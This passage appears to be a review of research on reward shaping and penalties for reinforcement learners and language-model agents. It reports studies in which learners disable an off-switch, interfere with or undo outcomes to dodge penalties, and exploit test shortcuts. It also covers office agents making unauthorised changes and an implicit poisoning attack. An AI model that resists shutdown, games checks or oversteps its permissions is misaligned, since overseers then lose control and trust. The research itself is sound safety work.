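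The designer couldn't use small payments to tell the avaricious players from the others, because they all behaved alike until the payment passed a threshold. It therefore spent the first 30 of 500 steps choosing payments that would reveal each player's type. By the end of those steps it had identified the types almost perfectly, while random payments took more than 300 steps to do the same. Its final gap and cost were close to those of a designer that knew the types from the start. In both tests, the true way of learning was on the designer's list of possibilities, and the designer could practise on simulations of everything on the list.

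### Large populations

Methods that follow each learner separately become impractical when there are many learners. Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, model the learners as a mean-field game (MFG), a large population in which each member's reward depends on what the population does on average. The designer doesn't know in advance where actions lead or what the members' base rewards are. The members must have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole game, which is a stronger condition than Zhang and colleagues require.

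The designer starts with a penalty for departing from the target policy, then adds a constant to every reward so that none is negative. Every member of the population receives the constant equally often, so it doesn't affect their choices. The constant also shrinks as the population approaches the target, which limits the total reward the designer has to add.

When the members have no base rewards, the accumulated steering gap and steering cost both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so their averages per round tend to zero. For a standard learning rule, each grows roughly like T^(3/4). The designer achieves this while still learning where actions lead, by steering the population towards whichever policy looks best under the most favourable model that fits the data.

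When the members do have base rewards, the gap still grows more slowly than time, but Widmer and colleagues guarantee only that the cost isn't much higher than a simple baseline's. The baseline tops up every reward to the maximum, so that no action is better than another. In a population version of the stag hunt, where the maximum is 5, the baseline pays nothing once everyone hunts. But if the target were for everyone to gather, it would pay each member 3 per round forever, even though gathering is already an equilibrium and needs no payment. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper baselines may exist.

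### A designer who can only act as a fellow player

Some designers can't add anything to the reward. A player who wants its partner to behave differently can only choose its own moves, but these can lower the reward the partner gets for some actions. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies a designer who controls one player while the other trains. It measures the designer's effort by how far the controlled player's policy departs from its normal one.

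In the smallest example, the designer's player chooses a or b, and the learner chooses a, b or neither. The learner gets 1 for matching, r for choosing neither, and 0 for a mismatch. The designer's player normally chooses a, so the learner does too, but the designer wants the learner to choose neither. The designer's best strategy is to choose a and b equally often, but the learner can still average 0.5 by choosing either one. The designer therefore succeeds only if r is at least 0.5 plus the margin. With r = 0.4 the designer fails, whereas a designer who could change the rewards would raise r above 1.

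If r is 0.7 and the margin is 0.1, the designer has to reduce how often its player chooses a from 100% to at most 60%, which it can't do if it controls the player less than 40% of the time. Mohammadi and colleagues found the same pattern in larger simulations. The target was harder to force when the designer had less influence over the player, and when the learner settled for policies further from its best.

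For larger tasks, even deciding whether the designer can force the target is provably NP-hard. The problem becomes manageable when the designer's moves affect the learner's rewards but not which state comes next.

In the stag hunt, the designer's player can get its partner to hunt without punishing it, by hunting in every round. A partner that learns from experience will find that hunting earns 5 and gathering earns 4. Until the partner switches, the designer's player gets 0 per round instead of the 2 it would get if both gathered. If the switch takes 50 rounds, the designer's player loses 100, which it recovers in another 34 rounds because it earns 3 more per round when both hunt than when both gather.

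### Punishment in the prisoner's dilemma

This generosity fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does better by defecting whatever the other does. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) uses a version that gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A Q-learner exploited a player that always cooperated, leaving that player with about 0.1 per round.

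A player can use tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever with such a player is worth 30, while defecting forever is worth 4 + 9 = 13. The punishment works on any learner with a discount factor above one third.

Punishing can lower the punisher's own payoff. Suppose two players both use tit-for-tat and one defects by mistake. If the other retaliates, they take turns defecting, and the retaliator's future is worth about 21, compared with 30 if it had forgiven. Under a rule called Pavlov, a player cooperates if both made the same choice last time and defects otherwise. After a mistake, both defect once and then return to cooperation, which is worth 28 to the injured player. Not punishing in the first round would give that player only 25.2, so punishing is in its interest.

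Babes and colleagues gave a Q-learner starting estimates based on the Pavlov rule, which has the same effect as adding a potential-based term to its reward. The table shows average rewards per round near the end of 40,000 rounds.

| Player | Against a Q-learner: lower quartile | Against a Q-learner: median | Against constant cooperation: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.10 | 0.11 | 3.00 |
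| Tit-for-tat | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary Q-learner | 1.51 | 2.78 | 3.97 |
| Q-learner with Pavlov estimates | 2.25 | 2.79 | 3.97 |

Tit-for-tat most reliably taught the Q-learner to cooperate, but it couldn't exploit a partner that always cooperated. The Pavlov estimates mainly improved the worse runs and hardly changed the median. They also stop helping if the partner learns too slowly, because the player then adapts to the partner before the partner adapts to the player.

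Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built learners called Reciprocators that learn for themselves how to reward and punish. A Reciprocator estimates how much each of its partner's actions raised or lowered its own expected return, compared with what the partner usually does. It keeps a running balance of these effects, minus its own effects on the partner. It then receives an extra reward equal to the balance times the effect of its next action on the partner, so it gains by hurting a partner that has hurt it and by helping one that has helped it. The designer changes only the Reciprocator's reward function and leaves the partner's unchanged.

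In Zhou and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 each. When an ordinary learner played a Reciprocator, the learner averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03. Only one rival method exploited the Reciprocator, scoring −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06, after practising on thousands of parallel training runs.

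When the learners had to estimate their returns from sampled games, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Once its partner cooperated predictably, the partner's actions matched what the Reciprocator expected, so the balance shrank, and the extra reward with it. The Reciprocator then began to defect for its own gain, and the partner defected more in response. These changes restored the extra reward for cooperating and restarted the cycle. In the stag hunt, by contrast, joint hunting lasts without any threat, because neither player gains by leaving it.

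Zhou and colleagues also tested a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for taking any coin and loses 2 when the other player takes one of theirs. If both players take every coin they can reach, their rewards average zero. Two Reciprocators learned to prefer their own coins and averaged about 8 per 32 steps. When a Reciprocator was paired with an ordinary learner, it led that learner to take more of its own coins, and both ended up with positive rewards. Zhou and colleagues set the weight of the extra reward by hand. The Reciprocators also maximise their return only within a single episode, so they can't choose to accept a loss in one episode to change how the partner behaves in the next.

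## Penalising side effects in small grid worlds

In the earlier cases, the designer knew which behaviour to discourage, such as crossing a cell or walking on grass. But a designer often can't list everything a learner might damage. Someone who trains a robot to carry a box across a room may never think to penalise breaking a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty for such cases. The designer keeps the task reward R and subtracts an amount that grows with how far the learner has changed its surroundings:

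R − β × d(current state, baseline state).

The deviation d measures how far the current state is from a baseline state, and β sets how heavily that difference counts. The designer has to choose a measure, a baseline and a value of β, but doesn't have to specify which objects to protect, such as vases.

### Counting the states a learner can still reach

One simple measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever return is impossible, so once an agent has broken one vase, breaking more doesn't increase the penalty.

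Krakovna and colleagues therefore measured lost options. Their measure, relative reachability, scores each possible state by how easily the learner could get to it. A state N steps away scores γ^N, and a state the learner can never reach scores 0. The deviation is the average drop in these scores compared with the baseline, ignoring any increases.

Suppose a room has 10 positions and two vases, each intact or broken, which makes 40 states. With γ = 1, a learner that has broken nothing can reach all 40. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only 20, so d = 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach 10, so d = 0.75.

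Krakovna and colleagues tested the two measures in a grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right. The learner can push it back later but then ends up on the wrong side of it, so neither path allows a return to the exact starting state. Learners penalised by the simple measure pushed the box into the corner, while those penalised by relative reachability took the longer path, because a cornered box makes many more states unreachable.

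### Three baselines

Using the starting state as the baseline, the most obvious choice, penalises the learner even for changes it didn't cause. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The learner gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and can reach it just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way. Once the customer eats the sushi, the learner can no longer reach any state with an uneaten dish, and is penalised for that. It therefore takes the sushi away from the customer. Lowering β doesn't help, because both paths earn the same reward and even a small penalty makes the learner prefer to take the dish.

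Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later gave a formal test for this fault, which they call an interference incentive. A penalty fails the test if doing nothing is not the best policy once the task reward is set to zero. A penalty on one cell of the two-route task passes, since a learner with no task would stay put. The sushi penalty fails because a learner with no task would gain by removing the dish. It leaves the base reward intact but gives the learner something else to pursue.

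The second baseline is the state the world would be in if the learner had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the learner has no reason to interfere. But this inaction baseline causes a different fault, called offsetting. In the vase world, a vase rides along a belt and will break at the end unless the learner takes it off, which earns a reward of 50. If the learner had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation on every later step. Suppose the penalty for this is 1 per step and 15 steps remain. If the learner leaves the vase safe, the penalties total 15. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks after four steps, they total about 4, and the learner keeps the 50.

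The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have followed if the learner had done nothing on just its last step. Krakovna and colleagues took it from work by Alex Turner and others, described below. In the sushi world, doing nothing for one step leaves the dish on its way to the customer, so the penalty gives the learner no reason to stop it. In the vase world, the learner incurs any penalty for the rescue only once, when it lifts the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing would leave the vase intact, so the deviation is zero, and putting the vase back would bring a new penalty.

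A direct comparison of the two states would miss delayed harm. If the learner puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, one step of inaction would no longer save it. The method therefore simulates both states forward, assuming the learner does nothing further, and compares the outcomes. This requires a model of the environment.

The table shows what learners did under relative reachability with a discount factor of 0.99.

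| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world | Box world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Took the sushi | Left the vase safe | Kept the box out of the corner |
| Inaction since the start | Left the sushi alone | Put the vase back on the belt | Kept the box out of the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Left the sushi alone | Left the vase safe | Kept the box out of the corner |

With γ = 1 (no discounting), the inaction baseline also worked in the vase world. Taking the vase off the belt leaves every state reachable, since the learner can always put it back, so there is no penalty to escape. With discounting, the states with a broken vase take slightly longer to reach, which counts as a small loss.

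Only the box world contains damage for the penalty to prevent. Learners without any penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. Those two worlds test whether the penalty itself causes damage, which it did when the baseline was badly chosen.

### How large β should be

Suppose the short route in the two-route example runs through one of the two vases. This route is worth 2 more to the learner than the longer one, but breaking the vase carries a penalty of 0.5β, so the learner takes the longer route if β is above 4. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If the omelette is worth 50 and breaking the eggs carries the same penalty, the learner makes it only if β is below 100. Any β between 4 and 100 therefore protects the vase and allows the omelette.

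The range can be much narrower. If the omelette is worth 3, β must be between 4 and 6. A cautious designer who starts at 13 and keeps halving will try 13, 6.5 and 3.25, and miss that range. The learner won't cook at 6.5 and breaks the vase at 3.25. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise this objection to tuning by trial and error in general.

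In their 2018 study, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and reported the best one for each penalty in each world. They chose it using a score that counted the side effect and was hidden from the learner. A designer who had such a score could penalise the side effect directly, so the results show that a suitable β existed but not how to find it. In their 2020 study, they chose the highest β at which the learner still completed its task, a rule that requires no knowledge of the harm.

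### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed the main alternative, attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer adds a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the learner doesn't pursue but must remain able to pursue. For each action, the learner works out how much it could earn under each auxiliary function after taking that action, and how much after doing nothing. The penalty is

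λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(nothing),

where Qᵢ is the value under auxiliary function i and λ does the job of β.

The auxiliary reward functions can be random. Wedging a crate in a corner interferes with many possible goals, so it is likely to lower the reward the learner could get under some of these functions. In a crate world like the one above, five random functions were enough to prevent the damage.

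Dividing by the total sets a clear upper limit on λ. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the learner can earn nothing under any auxiliary function, so the fraction equals 1. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, which leaves the learner with 1 − λ after the penalty. This is 0.33 at Turner and colleagues' usual setting of λ = 0.67, and if λ is above 1, the learner never goes to the goal. When λ was small, the learner caused damage again.

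AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because a learner that is about to be switched off can gain ability by disabling the switch. It can then earn more under almost every auxiliary function than if it does nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not cover this gain, but AUP counts it as a large change.

Turner and colleagues compared versions of the method in five small worlds. "Yes" in the table means the learner behaved as well as possible.

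| Method | Spares the crate | Avoids a pacing person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Leaves a rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, planning ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, without planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
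| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Relative reachability failed twice here because this version used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their design choices. In the sushi, vase and box worlds, the two measures did equally well with the stepwise baseline. The baseline therefore mattered more than whether the penalty counted states or rewards.

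The planning version had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. The learner had no model, and it disabled the off-switch because the penalty for doing so was far too small. Suppose an auxiliary function gives 1 for every step the learner stays on. With γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 and being switched off is worth 0. But the learner can do nothing for one step and still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now appears to be worth only 1 more than waiting, and the penalty is based on that small difference.

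### A larger and less orderly world

These grids had dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. According to the paper, both measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP there with a single auxiliary reward function. They trained a network to compress images of the game into one number and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The task rewards did not depend on green cells, so the damage score measured how far the learner had disturbed green patterns. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

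| Task | Damage, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A learner trained with a penalty can't earn more task reward than the best policy for that reward, but the learners trained without one may not have found that policy. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have sped up learning, as a shaping reward can.

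They also tested a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In two of the three tasks without random new cells, it prevented more damage than AUP, but learners trained with it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, those learners wandered and usually earned nothing. The starting-state baseline had the same weakness in the sushi world.

Turner and colleagues raised λ gradually during training, from 0.001 to 0.1, because a learner penalised heavily before it can adapt ends up doing nothing. A final value of 0.5 made the learner more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. Using four or eight auxiliary functions made the results worse, and they couldn't explain why. The main results were measured on the levels the learners trained on. When every episode used a new level, damage rose but stayed below that of the unpenalised learner.

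### The door that stays open

The stepwise baseline also has a fault, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrated in 2020. In their example, a learner has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation of the learner doing nothing after it opens the door includes the broken vase, so the learner incurs the penalty immediately. Closing the door takes an extra step and doesn't cancel the penalty, so the learner leaves it open and the vase breaks.

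They therefore recommended comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the learner had done nothing since the start. In that baseline the vase is intact, so the learner avoids a penalty by closing the door. Their new method gave the learner a bonus for still being able to reach randomly chosen goals, but only goals that it could also have reached after doing nothing. In the sushi world, learners took the dish in every episode without this condition and never with it. In a puzzle with three boxes, unpenalised learners left all three in positions they couldn't undo. A neural-network version of the method reduced this to about one box per episode, while the exact version ran out of memory.

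But returning to the older baseline also brings back the learner's reason to undo a rescue. According to Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues address this by rewarding the learner for every state in which the task is complete, so that undoing the work loses more reward than it avoids in penalties. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to do this may also lead the learner to ignore other damage. Many tasks have no final state to reward, and a learner that keeps collecting reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers need a baseline that lets a learner close the door but not return the vase to the belt. For tasks with a clear goal, they suggest using a causal model to identify the consequences of reaching it, and protecting only those from being undone.

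### When change is not the same as harm

Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example shows why the amount of change can be a poor guide to harm. One process releases 10 kg of oxygen and another releases 2 kg of poison for the same output, so a penalty on the mass of waste favours the second. Raising the penalty weight β eventually shuts the plant down, while lowering it allows the plant to release poison. AUP can partly fix this because the designer can choose auxiliary functions that depend on clean air. But the designer then has to know that clean air matters, and the method was supposed to make that sort of knowledge unnecessary.

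Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, a learner driving on a winding road incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have wrecked the car anyway. In 2020 they argued that the baseline represents what would happen by default and doesn't have to be safe, since the learner doesn't cause the bad outcomes in it. This is a reasonable account of responsibility, but it doesn't help someone designing a self-driving car. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but the designer would have to define it separately for each kind of task.

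In some worlds, any movement eventually changes the weather. The better a learner there predicts the consequences of its actions, the more differences it finds between acting and doing nothing, and the larger its penalty for ordinary movement. Lindner and colleagues favour Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of particular outcomes. A step to the left may change whether it rains on a given day next month, but it hardly changes the chance of rain. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of this idea.

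### From grids to language models

Later researchers have reused parts of these designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only losses, the choice that led learners to disable the off-switch in Turner and colleagues' test. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) protects the switch separately. It ranks limited side effects below obedience, access to the switch and truthfulness, but above the task reward. The paper describes AUP-style measures as workable for chats of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and leaves agents that use tools for hours to future work.

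*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted AUP to already-trained language models. One model scores the available actions by how well they serve its task. Weaker models then score the same actions, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default action. The penalty affects only which action the system takes, not the first model's scores.

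Overman and Bayati adjust λ as the system runs, adding η × (loss − α) to it after each step, where α is the violation rate they accept. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a step without one lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady when one step in ten is a violation. They also prove that above some finite λ the system always takes the default action, provided every other action carries some penalty.

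They tested the method on text adventure games with moral choices. The table shows averages over ten runs of one game.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

This largely solves the problem of choosing λ, but somebody still has to recognise violations. The games came with a list of 13 kinds of ethical violation, which a model used to judge each action, so the method again depended on a designer listing harms. Because the games had no option to do nothing, the default was whichever action had the fewest violations. Overman and Bayati add that the method isn't well suited to very rare disasters, since it controls only a long-run rate.

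*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly measured side effects in language-model agents instead of training against them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of permitted changes, and any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, counted as a side effect. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, they acted without asking 39% of the time, although they were instructed to ask. Adding a confirmation policy to the prompt cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in the three models tested, but lowered their success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

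## Penalising the path of a language-model agent

The office agents at the end of the previous section made unauthorised changes in about one in eight of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A reward for success alone gives an agent no reason to avoid such changes. If a program can recognise a forbidden action, the designer can subtract a fixed amount from the reward each time the agent takes it. Bojie Li and Noah Shi tested this method in *RLVP* (July 2026). Shi is at the University of Washington. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an assistant for phone calls and account management and so has a direct interest in the method. In their main example, an agent settles a billing dispute by phoning outside business hours or skipping a bank's authentication steps, and earns the same reward for the settlement as an agent that does neither.

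### Rewards at the end and penalties along the way

The agent earns an outcome reward if it completes the task. A rule engine, an ordinary program with no learned parts, also checks each action against the agent's current situation. It subtracts λ for a forbidden action, such as calling before completing a required check, and adds β when the agent carries out a required step.

Li and Shi attach each penalty to the piece of text that produced the action, so training makes that action less likely in that situation. A penalty on the whole attempt would also discourage the sensible steps around the action. Li and Shi also rescale the outcome rewards and the path rewards separately before combining them, so that neither dominates, whereas most earlier cases use the plain sum R + F. If the rescaling divides by the spread of the path rewards, for example, doubling both λ and β has no effect.

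The training is group-relative, as in Dong and colleagues' experiments. An attempt's reward relative to its group's average is called its advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. When only success earns a reward, this happens if all the attempts fail, which is common early in training, or if they all succeed.

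Penalties can distinguish between attempts that have the same outcome. Suppose a model tries four times to fix a bug and fails each time, and λ is 0.5.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage from outcome | Forbidden actions | Path reward | Advantage from path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.625 |

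The model learns to prefer the first and third attempts. If all four attempts had succeeded, the outcome rewards would all be 1, and the last column would be the same.

This works only if the attempts differ in how often they break the rules. Many groups of attempts in Dong and colleagues' experiments contained no violations, but in Li and Shi's tasks, agents trained on the outcome alone broke a rule in nearly every episode.

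A credit for partial progress can also distinguish failed attempts from one another, but only if some of them make progress. In 156 attempts to repair software, a model with 30 billion parameters passed none of the hidden tests it was supposed to fix, so a credit for each test passed would have taught it nothing. Bad moves are more common in failed attempts than partial progress is.

Li and Shi checked this by training a smaller model on bugs that it could almost never fix. When trained on the outcome alone, the model took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With path rewards, the number rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Part of that increase came from credits for running tests and making edits. But actions that carried only a penalty, such as repeating a command that had just failed, also became rarer. The model still fixed almost none of the bugs.

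### What the penalties changed

The first full tests used small system-administration and customer-service tasks with three kinds of rule: check a precondition before acting, don't repeat a request that was just refused, and read something before changing it. Models rewarded only for success solved the tasks but broke the rules almost every time. With path rewards, nearly all episodes were free of violations and success stayed high. This held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they didn't avoid violations by doing less.

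Li and Shi then used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents type real commands into a computer. They penalised destructive commands, such as those that delete a database. The table shows averages over five training runs of a model with 4 billion parameters.

| | Outcome reward alone | Outcome reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Success rate | 0.122 | 0.097 |
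| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell to less than a fifth of their former level, while the agents did more work. Violations per productive action fell from about 0.93 to about 0.05.

The success rates are weak evidence of how much the penalty reduced performance, because the model could rarely do these tasks even without it. The results also varied a good deal between runs, with standard deviations of 0.076 without penalties and 0.060 with them. With only five runs of each kind, even a drop of half in the success rate would be hard to distinguish from chance. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist in more capable models but haven't tested one on this benchmark.

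Their results on a simulated airline's customer service suggest that rules can make an agent perform worse. Some of the rules came from the airline's policy, such as never changing a basic-economy reservation. Late in training, agents trained with these rules averaged a reward of 0.35, against 0.50 for agents trained on the outcome alone, though at their best they came close to the other agents' peak. The rules excluded changes that the airline didn't allow, but they didn't indicate which of the permitted changes the customer wanted.

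### When the penalty stands alone

In the two-route example, heavy penalties on both routes led the learner to stay put. Li and Shi found the same thing with a 30-billion-parameter model that was learning to prove theorems. When its only training signal was a penalty for each proof step that caused an error, its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs. A model can avoid this penalty entirely by not attempting a proof. When they added a credit for progress, one run reached a perfect score, but the other two still collapsed. Three other signals, none of which included a penalty, kept the model working in every run.

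A reward for success prevents this collapse only if its expected value exceeds the expected penalties. Suppose success is worth 1, the agent succeeds three times in ten, and an attempt involves two violations on average. If the designer adds the reward and penalties together, a penalty of 0.1 per violation makes an attempt worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is better than doing nothing. At 0.2 per violation, an attempt is worth −0.1, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to avoid violations does better by giving up. If the agent succeeds only one time in ten, a penalty of 0.05 is enough to make an attempt worth no more than doing nothing.

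Li and Shi propose four rules for designing a penalty:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can recognise, never a lack of progress. The easiest way to take no unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the reward for success as the main reason to act, and use the penalty only to influence how the agent acts.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that the agent should have taken. Without the credits, agents learned the rules more slowly and less reliably.
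4. Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the right action early in training, and check its actions in a way that it can't exploit.

The last rule came from two failures. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it didn't, the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. The agent never read the access file on its own, so it never earned the credit for reading it, and every method that relied on rewards alone failed. After one scripted demonstration, it succeeded on all the test tasks.

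In the other, a model judged its own actions in place of the rule engine. It caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported weren't real. Agents trained on its judgements broke the rules 0.94 times per episode, compared with 0.38 for those trained with the rule engine. A version of the judge that stayed fixed during training did no better, so Li and Shi blame the false reports.

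### Phasing the penalty out

Li and Shi's full method also phases out the path rewards once the agent follows the rules consistently. They call this safe, and the high compliance on the simpler tasks came from training that included this phase-out. But they do not separately compare violations before and after the penalty ended. They did test phasing out a reward in theorem proving, but that reward was the credit for progress, and removing it made little difference.

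According to the theory of lifted penalties given earlier, the agent's behaviour after the penalty ends should depend on the reward gap between violations and compliant attempts. If breaking the rule has no effect on success, the gap is zero, so training doesn't push the agent back towards its old behaviour, although it may still drift. If breaking the rule makes success more likely, the old behaviour should return once the agent has tried it often enough.

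It isn't clear which of these applies to the agents Li and Shi have in mind. They describe the rules as neutral with respect to the outcome, but also say that breaking such rules often raises the apparent success rate. A phone agent that gets more settlements by skipping authentication would have a reason to start skipping it again.

How quickly violations might return after the penalty is removed depends on how often the agent still commits them. If an agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 attempts and trains in groups of eight, about one group in 125 contains a violation. The TerminalBench agents averaged 0.66 violations per episode, or more than five per group of eight, so they would have had many opportunities to learn that the penalty was gone.

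Keeping path rewards throughout training can also harm performance. In a file-handling task with four stages, agents under continued pressure from these rewards drifted into long, overly compliant episodes. Phasing the rewards out protected the agents' final success rate.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write counselling replies and short stories. The base reward came from a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. Every five training steps, another model checked 32 responses for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and it could add one new penalty to a list. Each penalty subtracted 0.5 from the reward of any response that showed the habit. The system removed penalties individually, dropping each one when none of the sampled responses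 triggered it.

In the counselling task, the rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, and the system dropped their penalties. The most common habits continued at low rates, so the system kept their penalties until the end. Dropping a penalty is less risky here than in a system that stops looking for habits, because this system can penalise a habit again if it returns.

These penalties also improved the counselling model's score on a separate benchmark, to 3.80 from 3.37 without penalties. Its average score from the reward model late in training was lower, at 0.92 instead of 1.00. The learner earned less base reward, as in the two-route example, but here the base reward was a flawed measure of what the designer wanted. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually started with "Okay".

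### How large a penalty has to be

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of penalty size on a model that solved programming problems. A solution that passed the visible tests earned a reward of 1, even if it used a shortcut instead of solving the problem. A monitor scored each attempt from 0 to 1 for signs of a shortcut, and the reward fell by that score times a penalty weight. The table shows results on problems that weren't used in training.

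| Penalty weight | Reward for a passing shortcut with a monitor score of 1 | Shortcuts as a share of passing solutions | Honest passes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 82% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 23 |
| 10 | −9 | 3% | 27 |

An honest attempt that fails earns about 0. At a weight of 0.5, a shortcut still earns more, so it remains the better choice on a problem that the model can't solve. At a weight of 1, a shortcut with the highest monitor score earns about the same as an honest failure, and one with a score of 0.9 earns about 0.1 more. At weights above 1, clearly detected shortcuts earn less than an honest failure. On problems that the model can solve honestly, even a small penalty makes honest work the better choice.

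In similar runs with a weight of 2, shortcuts made up only 2% to 3% of passing solutions, so increasing the weight to 10 gained little. This fits the earlier examples, in which a penalty's size stopped mattering once the penalty had changed how the options ranked.

The length of training mattered as well as the size of the penalty. When Jiang and colleagues continued training at a weight of 1, the share of shortcuts fell to zero. All these figures come from a model whose instructions allowed shortcuts. Under neutral instructions, the model took them in only 0.9% of attempts. More generally, Hochberg (2026) points out in *Fixed or just hidden?* that penalising only detected conduct can favour conduct that the detector misses.

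The same penalty can also affect two models very differently. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 to turn written descriptions into diagrams of business processes. A valid diagram received a reward between 0 and 1, depending on its quality. An invalid output received −1 in some runs and 0 in others.

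| Model | Reward for an invalid output | Valid diagrams, out of 105 | How well valid diagrams followed the notation's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0 | 104 | 0.750 |
| Qwen | −1 | 101 | 0.888 |
| Llama | 0 | 99 | 0.917 |
| Llama | −1 | 102 | 0.926 |

The penalty hardly changed the number of valid diagrams from either model, but it made Qwen's valid diagrams much better. The difference for Llama wasn't statistically significant. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept Qwen's outputs varied and made it less likely to settle on a single template.

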